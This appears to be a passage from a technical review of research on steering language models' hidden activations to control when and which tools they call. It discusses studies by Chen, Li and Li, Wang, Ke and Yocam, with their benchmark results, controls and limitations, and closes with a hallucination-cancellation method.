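Experiments on whether a model calls a tool at all show another problem with steering the last layers, which is that a stronger intervention can have a smaller effect. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) computed the difference in mean activations between requests on which a model was most and least likely to open a call, and tested this vector at every layer of Qwen3-4B. It had almost no effect before layer 7, and from layers 21 to 24 greater strength always had a larger effect. The final layers gave the largest but least predictable changes. At layer 27, subtracting the vector at strength 2 lowered the log-probability of a call by 11.6, but subtracting it at strength 4 lowered it by only 3.9.

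### How much comes from the request alone?

Researchers can also use the tool vectors to predict which tool a request needs, by finding the vector closest to the request's hidden state. On MetaTool, a benchmark that offers ten similar tools for each request, this method found the right tool 72% of the time for Gemma 3 4B, 43% for Qwen3-4B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. A sentence encoder, a small separate model that turns text into a vector, scored 75% from the request alone. A tool prediction read from a model's hidden state may therefore reflect what the request means rather than what the model is about to do.

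To separate the two, the researchers shuffled the tool list. Sometimes the new order changed the model's answer to the same request, so a predictor using only the request could not determine which answer went with which order. In Gemma 3 4B, the closest vector matched the answer given under the same order 172 times and the answer under the other order 75 times. In Qwen3-4B, the counts were tied at 76 each, and the Llama-3.1-8B result, 92 to 80, did not pass the test the researchers had set in advance. Only the Gemma result was clear evidence that the last-layer state contained the model's own choice.

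The same doubt applies to using the vectors to warn of errors. Wrong calls were more common when a request was almost equally close to two tool vectors. On the Berkeley benchmark, the difference in closeness detected errors with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 in three models, though each model had made only 10 to 19 errors. But nearly all the errors occurred on tool lists where at least two tools had example requests to build vectors from. Checking only whether a list met this condition, which requires no model, gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within the lists that met it, the difference in closeness had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.63.

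The researchers tried using the warning to correct errors. In the calls with the smallest gaps, they replaced the model's chosen tool with the one whose vector was closest. This lowered accuracy in every model, whether they changed 10% of the calls or 50%.

### Where changed decisions end up

Steering a model away from a wrong action guarantees the right one only if there are two possible actions, and When2Call has four. Li and Li give the example of a steering vector that makes the model ask the user a question instead of calling `search_flights`. If the user never named a departure city, the question is correct. If the user wanted a flight's status, which no available tool can provide, the model should have declined, so the question is also an error. If the request was complete, the original call was correct and steering introduced an error.

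Li and Li built a separate vector for each kind of error, such as calling a tool when the model should have declined. A probe read the hidden state and decided whether to apply one of the vectors. In Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the probe selected 200 wrong decisions and 93 correct ones, with these results:

| Before steering | After steering | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 107 |
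| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 46 |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 47 |
| Right | Right | 41 |
| Right | Wrong | 52 |

The net gain of 55 decisions (107 − 52) raised accuracy on the 548 test requests from 48% to 58%. However, steering made more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to wrong. This was still true when Li and Li required the probe to be 90% confident before steering.

They then ran a more demanding test on three other models, fixing every vector, threshold and strength before opening the test data. The test covered only cases where the model called a tool when it should have declined. An intervention passed only if more than half of the decisions it changed became correct, with a confidence interval entirely above half. The confidence interval for the overall gain also had to be entirely above zero. The table shows this gain as the number of errors corrected minus the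 number turned into other errors, divided by the total number of errors of this kind.

| Model | Errors | Corrected | Turned into another error | Gain (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 38 | 14 | 27.6% (11.5% to 42.5%) | Passed |
| Qwen3-4B | 124 | 37 | 27 | 8.1% (−4.8% to 20.2%) | Failed |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 17 | 10 | 7.3% (−3.1% to 17.7%) | Failed |

The two failures do not show that steering is useless in those models. In Qwen3-4B, steering changed only 64 decisions, of which 58% became correct. Li and Li estimate that it would take 245 changed decisions to reliably distinguish such a rate from 50%.

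Qwen3-8B's pass also has limits. Steering was applied to only six correct decisions. It spoiled none of them, but with so few cases the true rate of damage could be as high as 39%. A control that changed the scores of the four actions directly, without changing the hidden states, corrected 37 errors and turned 21 into different errors. The differences between these results and those from steering could be due to chance, so internal steering has not been shown to work better here than adjusting the output.

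An intervention can look successful even when the vector is random, perhaps because almost any disturbance helps a model that makes the same mistake very often. In Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen vectors increased the number of correct decisions by 79, while ten random vectors of equal size increased it by 25 on average and one increased it by 50. In Mistral-7B, the chosen vectors added 12 correct decisions, fewer than the random vectors' average of 29. In Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random vectors did at least as well as the chosen ones.

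Li and Li also found that they could not always steer a state that a probe could read. Their probe was about equally accurate across the middle layers, but the effect of steering dropped sharply within that range. A layer where a probe works well may therefore be a poor place to intervene.

### Turning tool calls up and down

The simplest remedy applies the same vector to every request. Chen and colleagues tested this in five models, which called a tool on 7% to 83% of requests before steering. Subtracting the vector at strength 2 stopped all tool calls. Adding it at the same strength made four of the models call a tool on every request. Qwen3-4B, which had the lowest rate before steering, called one on 82%.

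More calls helped when the model had been using tools too little. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a working web search and asked it factual questions about obscure subjects, drawn from the least-viewed tenth. Without steering, it almost never searched and got 29% right. With steering, it made about 1.1 searches per question and got 56% right. A search was nearly always worthwhile for these questions, so the result shows little about whether the steered model searches selectively. In a separate test across all levels of popularity, steering added calls mostly for less popular subjects.

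Vectors that reduce a model's reluctance to use tools can cause new errors when applied too strongly. At strength 3, Qwen3-4B began to produce malformed calls. At high strengths, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, produced calls with invalid or unknown tool names.

The vector does not control the decision by itself, at least in Qwen3-4B. Chen and colleagues set every request's position along the vector to the same value, which removes the natural variation between requests. Moving that value from two standard deviations below the average to three above raised the call rate from 1% to only 16% in Qwen3-4B, compared with 1% to 100% in Gemma 4. Something else in Qwen3-4B's hidden states must also affect whether it calls a tool. Gong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the tool-call vector in Qwen3-8B.

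Whether fewer calls are an improvement depends on the task. In earlier work with a separate vector for each tool, Chen and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B's code calls on mathematics problems from 1.93 to 0.35 per problem, and accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.3%. On questions that required current information, cutting searches from 2.05 to 1.50 lowered accuracy from 56% to 45%, and raising them to 3.87 also lowered it, to 44%. Accuracy in mathematics fell further for Mistral-Small, from 76.0% to 65.4%, when it almost stopped running code.

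### Steering only when a detector expects an error

A single setting for all requests trades one error for another, so several methods use a detector to decide when to steer. The activation steering adapter, or ASA, which Wang and colleagues designed for models that call tools too rarely, works in both directions. A probe estimates the probability p that the request needs a tool, and the software compares it with a threshold τ:

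- If p is above τ, it adds a vector that promotes calls.
- If p is below 1 − τ, it subtracts the vector.
- Otherwise, it leaves the hidden state alone.

With τ = 0.6, for example, the method pushes the activations towards a tool call when p = 0.8, pushes them away from one when p = 0.3, and leaves them unchanged when p = 0.5. It makes the change once, at the last token of the prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, at layer 18. They report that the F1 score rose from 0.18 to 0.50. This score combines the share of the model's calls that were necessary with the share of necessary calls that it made. The published rates correspond to 96 requests that needed a tool and 96 that did not, which gives the following counts.

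| | No steering | ASA | ASA without the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary calls made | 11 of 96 | 34 of 96 | 35 of 96 |
| Needless calls | 14 of 96 | 5 of 96 | 48 of 96 |
| Calls naming a permitted tool | 24 of 25 | 29 of 39 | 60 of 83 |

The detector made little difference to how many of the necessary calls the model made, but without it the model also called a tool on half of the requests that needed none. With ASA, the model still missed 62 necessary calls. ASA also reduced the share of calls that named a permitted tool from 96% to 74%, and the share in a valid format from 100% to 88%. These are considerable losses for software that has to run the calls, although Wang and colleagues describe the calls' validity as stable.

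Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, used separate detectors for needless and missed tool calls, each based on a small set of MLP neurons. One or two neurons were enough to predict missed calls and 2 to 16 to predict needless ones, with an AUROC of about 0.90 to 1.00. These scores are for clear cases, since the researchers kept only requests that the model got right in all eight attempts or wrong in all eight.

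Changing the neurons that best predicted an error had no more effect on it than changing control neurons, and random sets of neurons were almost as good for detecting errors. Ke and colleagues therefore chose neurons for steering by how much they write to the residual stream, much as Gao and colleagues had measured the contributions of H-neurons. They calculated the mean difference in what these neurons wrote between correct and failed runs, and added it at several layers. The table shows the results of applying this steering to every request in order to suppress tool calls.

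| Model | Calls when the prompt offers no tool | Correct calls when a tool is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.4% → 1.1% | 86.7% → 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.4% → 11.4% | 75.6% → 71.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.1% → 1.1% | 95.6% → 91.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.0% → 2.3% | 76.7% → 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% → 0.9% | 68.5% → 66.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.5% → 0.5% | 7.8% → 0.0% |

Legitimate calls fell in every model. Using the detectors to set when to steer, and in which direction, reversed this. Averaged over the six models, needless calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and correct calls when a tool was needed rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. About half of that rise comes from Gemma-3-4B, which went from 7.8% to 50.8%. The improvement in both measures is encouraging, because the preference training that Yin and colleagues tried reduced invented tools but weakened tool use.

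Controls on Qwen3-4B show what each part of the method contributes:

| Method | Needless calls | Correct calls when a tool is needed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.1% | 75.6% |
| Detectors and chosen vectors | 3.4% | 91.1% |
| Detectors and a random vector | 5.6% | 80.0% |
| Shuffled detector decisions and chosen vectors | 24.3% | 71.1% |

With the detectors in place, a random vector removed nearly as many needless calls as the chosen one. Most of that improvement therefore came from detecting which requests would fail, perhaps because almost any disturbance of this size could stop a call. The choice of vector mattered much more for producing calls the model would otherwise have missed. The probe that chose an opening sentence for each When2Tool request also succeeded partly because it treated requests differently from one another.

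The method does not address two kinds of error. Ke and colleagues count an error on a request without tools only if the model produces a call, so the Blue Elephant reply would count as a correct decision not to call. Steering also did not change how often arguments were wrong, in either direction. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* also reports failed attempts to control an argument's value. One vector can make a call more or less likely across many requests, but it could hardly contain the right city for each of them. This gap is serious because wrong values were the most common error that Yeats and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B.

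### Cancelling the signal behind false answers

In *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to factual questions. They trained probes to tell true answers from false ones and kept the layer where the probe worked best, layer 15 of 32 in LLaMA 3-8B. They selected the 50 numbers in the hidden state that the probe most strongly associated with false answers. For each number, they set a baseline b so that the number is below b for 80% of true answers.

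While the model runs, the probe gives the probability c that the current state belongs to a false answer. If c is above 0.45, the software shrinks every selected number h that exceeds its baseline:

h ← h − 0.9 × c × (h − b)

If h is 3, b is 2 and c is 0.8, the new value is 3 − 0.72 = 2.28. Numbers below their baseline stay as they are.

Changing LLaMA 3-8B's activations raised its accuracy from 29% to 33% on 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. This is a net gain of four answers, but Yocam and colleagues don't report how many correct answers became wrong. Even if none did, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. The two smaller models they tested each got one fewer question right. The probe's training questions also came from TruthfulQA, so the gain may not carry over to other questions.

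Yocam and colleagues compared their method with DoLa, a technique by Chuang and colleagues that amplifies what the late layers add to a prediction. DoLa increased the same model's number of correct answers by eight, although it does not try to identify activations associated with hallucination. Yocam and colleagues argue that their method is more selective because it lowers the probe's estimate much more for false answers than for true ones. But several variants that were selective in this sense left accuracy unchanged. These variants altered a stored hidden state after the model had computed its output, so they could change only the probe's estimate.

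The evidence on side effects is favourable but limited. The method left LLaMA 3-8B's score on 100 general-knowledge questions at 42%, and its ability to predict ordinary text was unchanged to four significant figures. This suggests that the method made almost no changes on the ordinary text, either because the probe rarely reached its threshold or because few numbers exceeded their baselines. The text-prediction test therefore gives little information about how much the method damages a correct answer when it is active.
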